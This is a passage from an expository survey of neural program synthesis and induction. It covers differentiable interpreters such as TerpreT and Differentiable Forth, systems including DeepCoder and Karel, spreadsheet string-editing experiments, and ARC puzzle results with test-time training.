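With only these resources, gradient descent almost never found a solution. As Gaunt and colleagues added wires and gates, more runs succeeded, and the expected time to find a solution did not clearly increase. Sketch generally took longer as the circuit grew. Spare capacity can therefore help gradient descent when nobody knows in advance how long the program needs to be.

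The learned circuit then contains gates that contribute nothing to the answer and make the circuit harder to read. Someone has to remove them afterwards, which is a mechanical job for a circuit. A person or a simple tool traces back from the outputs and deletes every gate that doesn't feed into them.

Programs in a richer language have the same problem. Feser, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Functional Programming*, used TerpreT to learn short programs that process lists, and printed the results with the unused lines in grey. This one adds k to every item of a list (in slightly simplified notation):

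```
r0 = the list
r1 = k
r2 = if r1 then r0 else r0              unused
r3 = for each item x of r0:
         c0 = x − 1                     unused
         c1 = c0 − 1                    unused
         c2 = r1 + x
         put c2 in the new list
r4 = r3                                 unused
r5 = r3                                 unused
return r3
```

Without the unused lines, anyone can see that the program adds k to each item. Other clutter is harder to remove. A learned program that checks whether any item is greater than k contains the line c0 = acc OR acc, where acc is the answer so far. The line does nothing useful, but a later line reads c0, so a tool that deletes only unused lines will keep it. The same program uses the list itself as the starting value of acc. To see that this is correct, a reader has to know that each register has separate slots for lists and for true-or-false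 values, and that when a register holds a list, its true-or-false slot contains 0, meaning false.

### How much the user has to supply

Feser and colleagues made learning easier by changing the language. They started with an assembly language, where a half-decided instruction can make everything after it uncertain. Suppose each of two lines is half "create a list cell" and half "do nothing". The next free place in memory is then 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the first cell contains a mixture of what the two lines would have written. Half-decided jumps are even worse, because the machine no longer has a definite current line.

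They removed most of this uncertainty in advance. Each step of a run gets its own memory cell, even if it doesn't need one. Built-in loops go through lists, so training only has to learn what to do with each item. Most lines can't overwrite earlier results, and numbers can't end up where a list belongs. Keeping different types of data apart raised the success rate for computing a list's length from 0.7% to 98.7%.

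The main test had 13 list tasks, with about 10²⁰ possible programs for each. Feser and colleagues made 300 runs per task and counted a run as successful only if the rounded program was right on all five training examples and 25 new ones. The versions based on plain assembly code always failed. With all four improvements, nearly every run succeeded at adding k to each item, 38% at summing a list, 18% at reversing one, and only 2% at finding the largest item. On three tasks, every run failed.

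Nearly all the runs that fitted the training examples also passed the test after rounding. Neural Random-Access Machines were much less likely to work after rounding, probably because they left more ways for a mixture of instructions to be useful than this language did.

For comparison, Feser and colleagues used λ², a search tool without a neural network. It solved ten of the 13 tasks and usually finds a program in milliseconds. On the three tasks λ² did not solve, gradient descent succeeded between 0.3% and 23% of the time, using the best version for each task. Feser and colleagues nevertheless conclude that differentiable languages are more promising for problems that involve images or hints in ordinary English.

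Their system still starts from a random program. In two other projects from 2016, the user supplies part or all of the program. In *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter* (Bošnjak, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2016), the user writes a sketch, which is a program with gaps, in Forth, a language that keeps its working values on a stack. Training fills each gap with the behaviour of a small neural network and leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

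One sketch contains the loops of bubble sort, with a gap where a network compares two numbers and determines whether to swap them. When trained on lists of two or three digits, the program sorted lists of 64 perfectly. When trained on lists of four, it was only 21% accurate, because sorting four digits takes the soft machine through 120 states and training became unstable. In a sketch for addition, the user writes the procedure that goes from column to column, and two networks learn to produce the carry and the digit. After training on one-digit numbers, the program added 32-digit numbers perfectly.

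These programs work on long inputs because of the loops and recursion that the user supplied. The learned part is a network, so it can't be read as text, but it is small enough to check. In the addition sketch, the two networks receive two digits and a carry, so there are only 200 cases. If the machine rounds its memory to definite values, as Bošnjak and colleagues did in their tests, a person can run all 200 and write the results in a table. Parisotto and colleagues call Differentiable Forth interpretable, which is true of the user's code, but the learned parts need to be tabulated first.

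Adaptive Neural Compilation requires the most from the user, who has to supply a complete, correct program and inputs whose regularity could make the task faster. Bunel and colleagues' compiler leaves every choice in this program slightly uncertain, with a probability of about 0.93 for each correct instruction. If the choices were fully certain, the gradients would be too small for training to change anything.

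Their ListK experiment shows what this can achieve. The original program follows a linked list one pointer at a time until it reaches item k. In the training data, the items always happen to be stored in order, two cells each, from cell 3 onwards. The learned program exploits this:

```
R2 = k
R6 = the place for the answer
R1 = R1 + R2           R1 started at 3, so it is now 3 + k
R2 = R2 − 1
R7 = max(R2, R1)       useless
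R7 = R6 + 1            useless
R1 = R1 + R2           now 2 + 2k
R1 = memory[R1]
memory[R6] = R1
stop
```

For k = 3 the program goes straight to cell 8, which holds the third item. The loop is gone, and the best learned program takes 11 steps on average, down from 18. Removing the two useless lines would save more time, but that would require moving several later lines up together, and gradient descent only makes small local changes. Because the program is readable, a person can also see that it will give wrong answers for any list that isn't stored in order.

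Although training started from a correct program, only 19% of the ListK runs produced one that was both correct on such lists and faster than the original. The rate was 12% when the starting program added by repeated counting and training had to discover the ADD instruction, and 84% when the task was to add 1 to each item of a list.

| System | What the user supplies | What training learns | What people can read |
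|---|---|---|---|
| TerpreT | examples | the whole program | all of it, if every important choice becomes definite |
| Neural Functional Programming | examples | a short program built around ready-made loops | all of it, with unused lines to remove |
| Differentiable Forth | examples and a program with gaps | what happens in the gaps | the user's part, and the gaps as tables if they have few possible inputs |
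| Adaptive Neural Compilation | a complete program and examples with some regularity | a faster program for similar inputs | usually all of it |

In the first two systems, a researcher also designed the language beforehand. Feser and colleagues' results suggest that this design work matters as much as the training.

More recent work has used compilation mainly to give networks known algorithms. *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024) builds on Adaptive Neural Compilation to do this for large language models. The compiled programs are readable because people wrote them, so they don't help with finding a program from examples.

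### Learned logic gates since 2022

Gradient descent has since become much better at producing circuits, though of a different kind. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022), Petersen and colleagues fix the wiring at random before training, so training only has to choose each gate's function from the 16 possible logic functions of two bits. After training, each gate keeps its most probable function and the network becomes an ordinary circuit. In TerpreT, training had to find the wiring as well, usually with few more gates than the circuit needed.

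The newer method relies on a huge number of gates. A version from 2024 used 61 million to reach 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. This fits what Gaunt and colleagues saw in the full adder, where spare gates made training easier. Using so many gates also makes the result far harder to read, because no one can follow 61 million of them, even though each has a definite function that anyone can look up.

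*Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues at Google, applies the method to a task with a known rule, Conway's Game of Life, where each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. There are only 2⁹ = 512 possible cases, so every one can be checked, and the learned circuit gets them all right. Gradient descent can therefore find a discrete program for this task that is still exact after rounding. But the circuit has a few hundred working gates, while the rule fits in a sentence: a cell is alive next time if it has three living neighbours, or if it is alive now and has two.

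## Networks that write a readable program for each new task

TerpreT can produce readable source code by gradient descent, but it has to start again from random numbers for each new task. Parisotto and colleagues instead trained one network to write programs for many string-editing tasks. DeepCoder also reuses one trained network across tasks, but only to guide a conventional search. A later network for the robot language Karel is also reused across tasks, and it writes programs with loops and conditionals.

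### Making the training data

To create artificial training data, Parisotto and colleagues enumerated the programs of up to 13 instructions in their DSL and set some aside for testing. This left almost five million programs, and they trained the network on fewer than two million of them. For each program, they used a set of rules to generate input strings that the program could handle. For example, a program that looks for the last space needs inputs that contain a space. The network received ten input-output pairs for each program.

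One of the real tasks that the trained system solved looks like this:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 732606129 | 0x73 |
| 430257526 | 0x43 |
| 444004480 | 0x44 |
| 371255254 | 0x37 |
| 635272676 | 0x63 |

Before writing a program, the network turns the examples into numbers. An LSTM reads each input and each output in both directions and produces a list of numbers for every character. A second stage slides the output along the input and compares the lists for the characters that line up. When the "73" in "0x73" lies over the "73" at the start of 732606129, the match indicates that the program should copy these two characters.

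With 100 attempts per task, the network solved 88% of unseen tasks using the LSTM alone. Comparing the strings by adding up the matches for each alignment reduced this to 65%, probably because the sum doesn't show where in the strings the matches occurred. The best versions of the comparison kept that information and reached 91%.

### Growing a program tree

The network builds a program by repeatedly applying the grammar of the DSL. It begins with e, which stands for a whole program. Here f stands for a piece of the output, p for a position, s for a constant string and k for a number. The program for the task above can grow as follows:

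```
e
Concat(f, f)
Concat(ConstStr(s), f)
Concat(ConstStr("0x"), f)
Concat(ConstStr("0x"), SubStr(v, p, p))
Concat(ConstStr("0x"), SubStr(v, ConstPos(k), p))
Concat(ConstStr("0x"), SubStr(v, ConstPos(0), p))
Concat(ConstStr("0x"), SubStr(v, ConstPos(0), ConstPos(k)))
Concat(ConstStr("0x"), SubStr(v, ConstPos(0), ConstPos(2)))
```

Each line replaces one unfinished symbol, and the program is complete when none are left. The network can make the replacements in a different order, so at each step it chooses both a symbol and a rule for replacing it. It can use only the rules of the DSL, so it can't write an ungrammatical program.

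The fifth line shows why the choice is difficult. It contains two copies of p, and the first has to become 0 and the second 2. The network stores one list of numbers, φ, for each symbol in the grammar, so the two copies start with the same list. To tell them apart, the network has to use their positions in the program.

Parisotto and colleagues solved this by treating the unfinished program as a tree. Concat is at the top, its two pieces are below it, and the unfinished symbols are among the leaves. The network attaches the encoded examples to every leaf, then passes information up the tree and back down:

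```
up      φ(node) = f_r( φ(child 1), ..., φ(child n) )
down    φ′(child 1), ..., φ′(child n) = g_r( φ′(node) )
score   z(leaf, rule) = φ′(leaf) · ω(rule)
choose  P(leaf, rule) = exp(z(leaf, rule)) / Σ exp(z)
```

Here r is the grammar rule that produced the node, and each rule has two small networks, f_r and g_r. On the way up, f_r combines the lists of a node's children into one list, until the list at the top summarizes the whole tree. That summary no longer shows where each node is in the tree. On the way down, g_r turns a node's list into a separate list for each child. The two copies of p get their lists from different parts of g_r's output, so the lists differ, and both carry information from the entire tree. The Recursive-Reverse-Recursive Neural Network is named for these two passes.

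The list ω(rule) represents a grammar rule. To score a replacement, the network multiplies each entry of φ′(leaf) by the matching entry of ω(rule) and adds the products. Suppose the first p scores 3 for becoming a fixed position and 1 for becoming the edge of a pattern, while the second p scores 2 and 1. The four probabilities are then 0.61, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.08, in that order. The network will most likely make the first p a fixed position. It then repeats both passes on the new tree.

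For comparison, Parisotto and colleagues trained an LSTM to write the same programs as a sequence of symbols, including the brackets that mark the levels of the tree. With 100 attempts per task, the LSTM solved 42% of unseen tasks and the tree network solved 91%. To write a program of 13 instructions, the LSTM makes about 100 decisions and the tree network makes at most 13.

### Random programs and real spreadsheets

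The network can write many candidate programs for a task, and ordinary code can run each of them on the examples and discard those that fail. These are the percentages of tasks solved with different numbers of candidates:

| Candidates per task | Unseen random programs | Real spreadsheet tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the best guess) | 63 | – |
| 10 | 79 | 13 |
| 50 | 89 | 21 |
| 100 | 94 | 23 |
| 300 | 97 | – |
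| 2,000 | – | 38 |
| 5,000 | – | 38 |

The random programs came from the same DSL as the training data, and the network received ten examples of each. A task counted as solved if at least one candidate gave the right outputs for all ten. The 94% therefore measures consistency with those examples, and some of these programs may fail on other inputs.

The 238 spreadsheet tasks came from Microsoft's Excel team and online help forums, with five examples each. The network solved 91 of them. Only 110 of the tasks have a solution within the 13 instructions used in training, and all 91 successes were among these. The network solved no task that needs four or more concatenations, such as rewriting "(425) 221 6767" as "425-221-6767", which joins five pieces. It sometimes came close, as when it was asked to turn "Bill Gates" into "Mr. Bill Gates" and wrote a program that leaves out the space after "Mr."

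A network trained to use ten examples solved only about 29% of the spreadsheet tasks. This is odd, because extra examples would help a person narrow down the rule. Parisotto and colleagues suggest that the encoder may have handled the extra examples poorly, or that fewer programs fit ten examples than five, which makes a fitting program harder to find. If the second explanation is right, some programs that passed on five examples would have failed on ten.

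### DeepCoder

A network doesn't have to write the program itself. In the system that Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) present in *DeepCoder*, a network predicts which functions the program will probably contain, and a conventional search finds the program. The DSL works on lists of whole numbers. Each line applies one function to an input or to an earlier result:

```
a = the input list
b = FILTER (<0) a       keep the negative numbers
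c = MAP (*4) b          multiply each by 4
d = SORT c              put them in increasing order
e = REVERSE d           reverse the order
```

Given [−17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11], this program returns [−12, −20, −32, −36, −68]. The output contains clues to the program, since its numbers are all negative, divisible by 4 and in decreasing order. DeepCoder's network learns to recognize such clues in five input-output examples and estimates the probability that each of 34 items appears in the program. The items include functions such as SORT and settings such as (*4).

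One of the searches first tries only the most probable items. If no program built from them fits the examples, it adds the next most probable ones and starts again. Balog and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to search with C items and T lines is proportional to Cᵀ. The program above has four lines and uses six items, so if these are the six most probable, the computation is proportional to 6⁴ = 1,296. With all 34 items, it is proportional to 34⁴, or about 1.3 million.

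If the network gives a necessary function a low probability, the search is slower but still reaches that function eventually. The network can also guide existing tools, including Sketch and λ². Balog and colleagues tested three-line programs and measured the time per task that each search needed to solve a given share of the tasks. The searches without the network used the overall frequency of each function instead.

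| Search | 20% of tasks, without network | 20%, with network | 60% of tasks, without network | 60%, with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | 41 ms | 2.7 ms | 314 ms | 110 ms |
| Adding functions gradually | 80 ms | 1.3 ms | 861 ms | 27 ms |
| λ² | 18.9 s | 0.23 s | 84.2 s | 13.5 s |
| Sketch | over 1,000 s | 2.1 s | – | – |

A network that wrote whole programs directly needed 292 seconds per task to solve 20% of the tasks. DeepCoder sped up the search for five-line programs after training on programs of only four lines. There are about 10¹⁰ five-line programs, and the depth-first search tests roughly three million a second, so trying them all would take nearly an hour.

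DeepCoder stops at the first program that fits the examples. Balog and colleagues distinguish this search problem from the ranking problem of choosing among several programs that fit, and they worked only on search. DeepCoder's programs could solve some of the simplest problems on programming competition websites, but the DSL does not let a program define its own loops.

### Several correct programs for one task

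Ranking becomes harder in a language with loops and conditionals. For Karel, Bunel and colleagues compare the program that repeats its steps four times, to leave a marker in each cell of a square, with this one:

```
def run():
    while(noMarkersPresent):
        putMarker()
        move()
        turnLeft()
```

On an empty grid, both programs leave the same four markers. The second stops after four steps because the robot is back on a cell with a marker. If one of the four cells already has a marker, the second program stops there, while the first adds another marker and continues. An example that starts with an empty grid therefore can't show which program the user wants.

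This causes a problem in training. Suppose that the training data contains the first program. Supervised training, which rewards the network for reproducing the program in the data, will penalize it for writing the second, even if both fit every example. Bunel and colleagues therefore trained their network in two stages:

```
first    maximize  log p(reference program | examples)
then     maximize  Σ p(P | examples) · R(P)     over programs P
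```

In the second stage, R(P) is 1 if program P works on all six examples of the task, including one that the network hasn't seen, and 0 otherwise. The sum covers only the most probable programs because there are too many to include them all. To find them, the network writes programs one word or symbol at a time and keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial programs. This procedure, called beam search, also produces the candidates when the network is in use.

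These are the results for the single most probable program:

| Training | Correct on all six examples | Same text as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.9% | 39.9% |
| Reward for correct programs | 75.7% | 8.2% |
| Also rewarding varied candidates | 76.2% | 31.3% |
| Also penalizing slow programs | 77.1% | 32.2% |

Even after supervised training alone, more than 40% of the correct programs differed from the reference. After training with the simple reward, the top candidates for a task were often the same program with useless steps added, such as a left turn followed by a right turn, or four left turns in a row. The reward depends only on what a program does, so it doesn't penalize these steps. The last version was slightly more accurate and penalized slow programs, which discourages such steps.

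When each network proposed 50 programs per task, the supervised network included a correct one for 86.4% of tasks, and the last version, trained for correctness, did so for 85.4%. Training for correctness therefore mainly improved the first guess. Choosing the correct program from the 50 is also difficult, because wrong programs can fit the five examples the user supplies.

### The price of readability

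These systems write readable programs because they use a language that people designed, but that language also limits what they can do. Parisotto and colleagues left conditionals out of their language, so their network could not write a program that treats two kinds of name differently, however much it was trained. Moving to a new type of task, such as from strings to lists, requires a new language and a new way of encoding the examples.

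Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues tried to avoid this work by having a network invent its own language (*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, 2026). They trained their system on shifting lists by one to five places. In its language, token 231 shifts a list one place and token 476 shifts it two. The system represents a shift of three as "231 231 231", and a shift of eight with four 231s and two 476s. It got 99% of shifts longer than those in training right, while the other methods got at most 10%.

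No one had to design the language, but it has no written rules either. The meaning of its tokens lies in the neural network that executes them, and Macfarlane and colleagues had to infer it from how the system uses the tokens. At the end of its search, the system runs a soft mixture of tokens rather than the single tokens a person would read, so the readable sequence only approximates the program that produces the answer.

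A network trained on artificial data can score well on similar tests but poorly on tasks unlike most of that data. Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, retrained the supervised version of the Karel network and got 73.5% on the original test. When they kept the test programs but generated new grids with a more even spread of sizes, walls and markers, accuracy fell to 27.9%. On grids where most cells held many markers, it was as low as 0.04%. The network also did badly on programs that were rare in training, with 0.64% for a while loop inside another while loop.

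Many of these failures were repairable. After training on the more varied grids, the network got between 57% and 80% on test sets where it had often been below 20%. *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2020)

 describes an equally effective repair, and that paper's method is to evolve training data that the network finds difficult. Real exercises remained hard, however. Shin and colleagues collected 36 Karel problems written for students, and the original network solved four. Many of the problems came with a single example, whereas the network had always received five. Training it on varying numbers of examples raised the score to 12.

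Later networks also struggle with longer programs. In *ExeDec*, Shi, Hong and colleagues (2023) tested synthesizers on programs that were longer than those in training or combined familiar functions in new ways. In DeepCoder's language, a network that wrote the whole program at once solved an average of only about 5% of these tasks. Their own system, which solved about 23%, predicts the result of the next line, writes a line to produce it, runs that line and continues from there. To turn [5, 3, −4] into [9, 16, 25], for instance, it might first produce the squares, [25, 9, 16], and then sort them.

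Repeated sampling partly makes up for these weaknesses. It is practical because, as *Narcissus* (2026) points out, testing a candidate takes little computation compared with finding one that passes. (That system uses a large language model's proposals to guide a conventional search, a division of labour much like DeepCoder's.) But testing 2,000 candidates on five examples also gives a wrong program more chances to pass.

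### A readable program from an opaque network

Kant's synthesis box lets the user see how the finished program works, but not how the box arrived at it. The tree network chooses ConstPos(2) using the numbers in φ, ω and the networks for each rule, and these numbers are as hard to read as the weights of a Neural GPU.

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a network with 350 million weights to write Karel programs without loops or conditionals, and 92.4% of its programs fitted their examples. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle from the network's activations as the network wrote each step. The simplest probe scored 63% and the largest 82%. The activations evidently contain some information about what the unfinished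 program does, but the probes don't explain why the network writes one step rather than another.

This may not matter to a user with one task. Anyone can read the program for the "0x" task and see that it copies the first two digits without converting them to hexadecimal, and the weights that produced it don't affect how it runs. The weights do matter to someone who wants to know how the synthesizer will handle the next task. Shin and colleagues found that the Karel network solved 99% of the loop-free programs in the original test set but only 16% of tasks that need a single action. The training data had contained no programs with fewer than two actions. They had to find this weakness by testing, as Price and colleagues did with long carries in the Neural GPU.

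Running a program on the examples proves only that it fits them. In the "0x" task, every input has nine digits, so a program that drops the last seven characters fits as well as one that keeps the first two. On a ten-digit number, the program that drops seven would keep three. *SynGuar* (Wang, Baluta and colleagues, 2021) counted the programs that fit the examples for a similar task, putting commas between the first four words of a string. About 10⁴² programs in its DSL fitted the first example, and 18 still fitted after twelve examples.

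They use a standard theorem to calculate how many more examples would be enough. If H programs remain, a synthesizer can return any program that also fits m new examples, where:

```
m > (1/ε) · ( ln H + ln(1/δ) )
```

With probability at least 1 − δ, the program will then be wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs. For H = 18, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, the right-hand side is 20 × (2.89 + 3.91) = 136, so 137 more examples are enough. That makes 149 in total, more than most spreadsheet users would type. The guarantee covers only inputs drawn at random from the same source as the examples, and it still allows one error in 20.

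Reading a program can reveal a mistake much sooner than adding examples can. After two examples of the comma task, the synthesizer wrote a program that takes the first two characters as the first word, because both examples happened to fit that rule. A person who knows what a word is can reject this program without a third example. The synthesizer lacked this knowledge, and its programs were still wrong after nine examples.

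## Synthesis and induction compared on the same tasks

A network that writes programs gives people something to read, but most spreadsheet users only want the right outputs. Devlin and colleagues compared how often synthesis and induction produce correct outputs. They trained a model of each kind on the same artificial data, using nearly identical networks, and tested both on 205 real tasks from Excel spreadsheets.

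### Two models for the same spreadsheets

Each spreadsheet task came with ten examples. The models received four of them and had to produce the other six outputs. A smaller task of the same kind looks like this:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| January | jan |
| February | feb |
| March | mar |
| April | ? |
| May | ? |

The program `ToCase(Lower, SubStr(1, 3))` solves the task by taking the first three letters and putting them in lower case. The language extends the one Parisotto and colleagues used by allowing functions inside other functions, any constant string, and a more flexible way of cutting out part of the input. It has about 30 million expressions, and a program can join several of them, so trying every program is infeasible.

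The training data came from 256 million random programs with four examples each. The inputs were random characters, such as "A6 g45P 10:63 Jf", with no real names or dates. Devlin and colleagues think this was enough because the network learns what the functions do rather than what spreadsheets look like. Training took about a day on two graphics processors.

For each example, one LSTM reads the input and another reads the output, using attention to look back at the input. A third LSTM writes the program one token at a time, and a token is a function name or a setting. Four examples need four copies of these LSTMs, all with the same weights, but the copies have to write a single program between them. At each step the model therefore combines their hidden states h₁ to h₄:

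```
m          = the largest value in each position of tanh(W·h₁), ..., tanh(W·h₄)
next token = softmax(V·m)
```

W and V are learned weight matrices. Each copy can keep attending to its own example while the model generates the program, whereas the tree network of Parisotto and colleagues had to summarize all the examples before it started generating.

The induction model has the same parts as the synthesis model, plus an LSTM that reads the new input. It generates the characters of the new output instead of program tokens, and it is never given a program.

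### Rejecting programs that fail on the examples

The synthesis model uses beam search to propose many programs, and ordinary code runs each one on the four examples. Suppose its favourite program for the months is `SubStr(1, 3)`. This turns January into "Jan" with a capital, so the system rejects it and moves on. If several programs pass, the system takes the one that the network considers most probable. (Devlin and colleagues also tried taking the shortest, which worked no better.)

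The induction model might also produce several candidates for April, such as "apr", "Apr" and "april". But nobody has supplied the correct output for April, so there is nothing to check them against. Someone could hide March and test whether the model predicts it from the other two months. A correct prediction would be encouraging, but it wouldn't settle which of the three strings is right for April.

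This difference accounts for most of the gap between the models. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which all six outputs were right:

| Model | Candidates considered | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 3 | 53% |
| Synthesis | 1 | about the same as induction |
| Synthesis | 100 | 81% |

With a single candidate, the two models did about equally well. The synthesis model did better only when it could generate many candidates and discard the bad ones. Considering more than three candidates did not help the induction model.

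Devlin and colleagues' main result of 92% comes from a stronger synthesis model, which reads each string in both directions and rejects unfinished programs whose output is already wrong. A program in this language mostly builds its output by joining pieces from left to right. If the output should be "Smith, John" and the first piece produces "John", no later piece can correct it, so the search drops the program immediately.

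| Synthesis model | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Parisotto and colleagues | 23% | 34% |
| LSTMs without attention | 51% | 56% |
| Best network with attention | 83% | 86% |
| The same network, with early rejection | 89% | 92% |

Part of the improvement over Parisotto and colleagues comes from the programming language, because about a fifth of the tasks need its new way of extracting substrings. With 100 candidate programs and early rejection, the system took about 0.3 seconds per task, which is fast enough for spreadsheet users.

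Passing the check doesn't make a program right. One of the failures that Devlin and colleagues print is a program that should rewrite telephone numbers with dots between their parts. It gets some of the country codes wrong:

| Telephone number | Correct country code | Program's country code |
|---|---|---|
| +44 118 909 3843 | 44 | 44 |
| +386 1 5800 839 | 386 | 38 |
| +1 617 225 2121 | 1 | 16 |

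The model's four examples all had two-digit country codes, and its program begins with `GetFirst(Digit, 2)`, which takes the first two digits. Anyone who reads that and knows that country codes vary in length can see that the program will fail on codes of other lengths. An induction model could make the same mistake, but the user would find out only from the wrong outputs.

### When induction did better

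Requiring all six outputs to be right favours synthesis, because a program usually gets all of them right or all of them wrong. The synthesis model was partly right on fewer than 10% of the tasks, compared with 33% for the induction model, which works out each output separately.

Devlin and colleagues therefore also measured the average share of correct outputs. The synthesis model with 100 candidates still beat the induction model, but only by 10 percentage points. That synthesis model solved 81% of the tasks completely, so the induction model's average was at least 70%. With one candidate, the synthesis model solved roughly 53% of the tasks completely and fewer than 10% in part, so its average can't have been much above 60%. The induction model must therefore have done better on this measure than the synthesis model with one candidate.

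The right measure depends on the product. A user who wants a whole column filled needs every row to be right, and a column with a few scattered errors may be worse than an empty one. If the spreadsheet only suggests a value for the next cell, the user sees each suggestion and can correct it, so the average is a fairer measure.

Induction may also have an advantage that this experiment couldn't show. With enough real examples, an induction model could learn without anyone designing a language. But only a few hundred real tasks were available, so Devlin and colleagues trained the model on examples generated from their language, which limited it to roughly the kinds of task that language can express.

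Typing errors affected the two models about equally. If a user who wants "Smith, John" types "Smith, Jhn", the right program fails the consistency check, and any program that passes has to leave out the "o". To handle this, Devlin and colleagues added typing errors to the training data and chose the program whose outputs need the fewest character changes to match the examples. Each random error then lowered each model's accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

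Excel's own Flash Fill also scored 92% on clean examples, though its developers had built it using these same tasks. Because it looks for exact matches, one or two wrong characters were enough to break it. In the comparison that Devlin and colleagues highlight, the synthesis model scored 80% on examples with errors and Flash Fill scored 6%. Neural networks therefore tolerated errors better than exact matching did, whether or not they wrote programs. But synthesis also produces a program that turns "john Smith" into "Smith, John", so a user who compares the program with the examples will notice the slip.

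### The same comparison on grid puzzles

The spreadsheet tasks suit synthesis because people designed the language for them. ARC's puzzles are more varied. Each one shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours, and the solver gets two attempts. A rule might involve symmetry, counting, or objects that fall until they hit something.

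ARC researchers mostly use "induction" in the opposite sense, to mean writing a program, so the two kinds of model are called program writers and direct predictors from here on.

To keep the comparison even, Li and colleagues started both models from the same language model, Llama3.1-8B-instruct, and trained them on the same puzzles. They built the puzzles from 100 Python files written by people, a set that later grew to 160. Each file contains an English description of a puzzle, a function that solves it and a function that generates new input grids. A large language model combined the descriptions into new puzzles and wrote code for them, and running that code produced the grids.

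The program writer learned to produce the Python function, and the direct predictor learned to produce the last output grid. On a new puzzle with examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) and a new input x, they work as follows:

```
program writer     draw up to 20,000 programs f
                   keep those with f(xⱼ) = yⱼ for every example
                   answer f(x)

direct predictor   answer the most probable grid, given the examples and x

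combination        use the program writer if any program passes,
                   otherwise use the direct predictor
```

The combination takes advantage of the fact that a synthesis model can often detect its own failure, because it can test its programs against the examples and find that none fits. An induction model always produces an answer but can't check it.

These are the percentages of 400 public puzzles that each method solved:

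| Setting | Program writer | Direct predictor | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 training puzzles, descriptions by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| 100,000 training puzzles, descriptions by GPT-4 | 18.8 | 15.3 | 26.5 |
| Largest training set, with extra training on each puzzle for the direct predictor | 38.0 | 43.0 | 56.8 |
| Small computing budget | 14.0 | 32.3 | 36.5 |

Neither method is clearly better. Without the extra training and a further step that compares predictions on altered copies of each puzzle, the direct predictor in the third row solved only 29.1%. The program writer's results dropped most when limited computing time allowed it to generate only a few hundred programs. That reduced version solved 4% of the puzzles in the ARC competition's private test set, while the direct predictor solved 18%. As with the spreadsheets, writing programs helps mainly when there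 is time to test many of them.

The combination does so well because each model mostly solved puzzles that the other did not. To check that this wasn't chance, Li and colleagues trained many models from different random starting points. Models of the same type, whether they wrote programs or predicted outputs directly, tended to solve the same puzzles.

On ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles that each test a single idea, models that write programs did better at counting, which takes one line of Python. Models that predict the output directly did better at judging whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical, which is easy to see but hard to define neatly in code. Models that write programs also have an advantage when a rule combines several ideas, because code makes it easy to chain steps together.

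This result differs from that of the spreadsheet comparison, where synthesis won. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider variety of rules in ARC. Spreadsheet tasks nearly always consist of cutting and joining text, so a suitable language can express them exactly, while some ARC rules depend on judgements that nobody has a neat formula for. The difference remained after training on 400,000 puzzles, though in theory it should disappear with unlimited training, because a large enough network of either kind could learn any of these rules.

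About 9% of the programs that fitted all the examples gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In about half of those cases, most of the other programs that fitted were right, so a majority vote would have removed the error.

The combined system came close to the average person, who solves 60.2% of these puzzles, but the best person solved 97.8%. The models did better than people on the fifth of the puzzles that people find hardest, and worse on the easiest fifth. Another team later improved the direct predictor, left the program writer unchanged and reached 61.9%. That team's system scored 47.1% without either of Li and colleagues' models.

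### Training on each puzzle

The extra training in that table is called test-time training. The system takes a trained network, trains it further on the examples of one puzzle, answers that puzzle, and then does the same for the next. This brief per-task training stores the rule for each puzzle in a new set of weights.

According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first ARC contest in 2020 solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through programs built from hand-written operations. In 2024, test-time training reached 53.5%. *ARC Prize 2024* reports that the best systems using only program writing or only direct prediction scored around 40%, so all the leaders that year combined the two.

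In 2025, a harder collection called ARC-AGI-2 replaced the original puzzles, which are now called ARC-AGI-1. At least two members of the public solved each new puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists a best AI score of 3% in May 2025, and treats any score below 5% as probably noise.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team, NVARC, reached 24.03% by November, at about 20 cents per puzzle. The top three teams all relied on test-time training. NVARC also trained its network on 266,000 artificial puzzles, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Chollet and colleagues describe the weights after test-time training as a program for solving the puzzle. This is a latent program in the sense used for spreadsheets, since nobody can read it.

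Some researchers have done away with the large pretrained network. The Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million weights. It keeps a current answer y and a list of working values z, and improves them in turn for a puzzle x:

```
repeat up to 16 times:
    repeat n times:   z = f(x, y, z)
    y = f(y, z)
```

A person can watch the answer grid change from round to round, as with the Neural GPU's grid, but the reasons for the changes are in z and the weights of f. The model solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2.

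CompressARC relies entirely on per-task training. For every puzzle, it starts a new network of 76,000 weights from random values, trains it on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, and produces one answer. Training looks for the shortest overall description of the puzzle, because a short description is more likely to have captured the rule than a long one that lists exceptions. A person looking for a short program would follow the same principle, but CompressARC uses gradient descent instead of searching through possible programs, and it produces no written program. Chollet and colleagues give its score as between 20% and 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-2 score may be too low to mean much.

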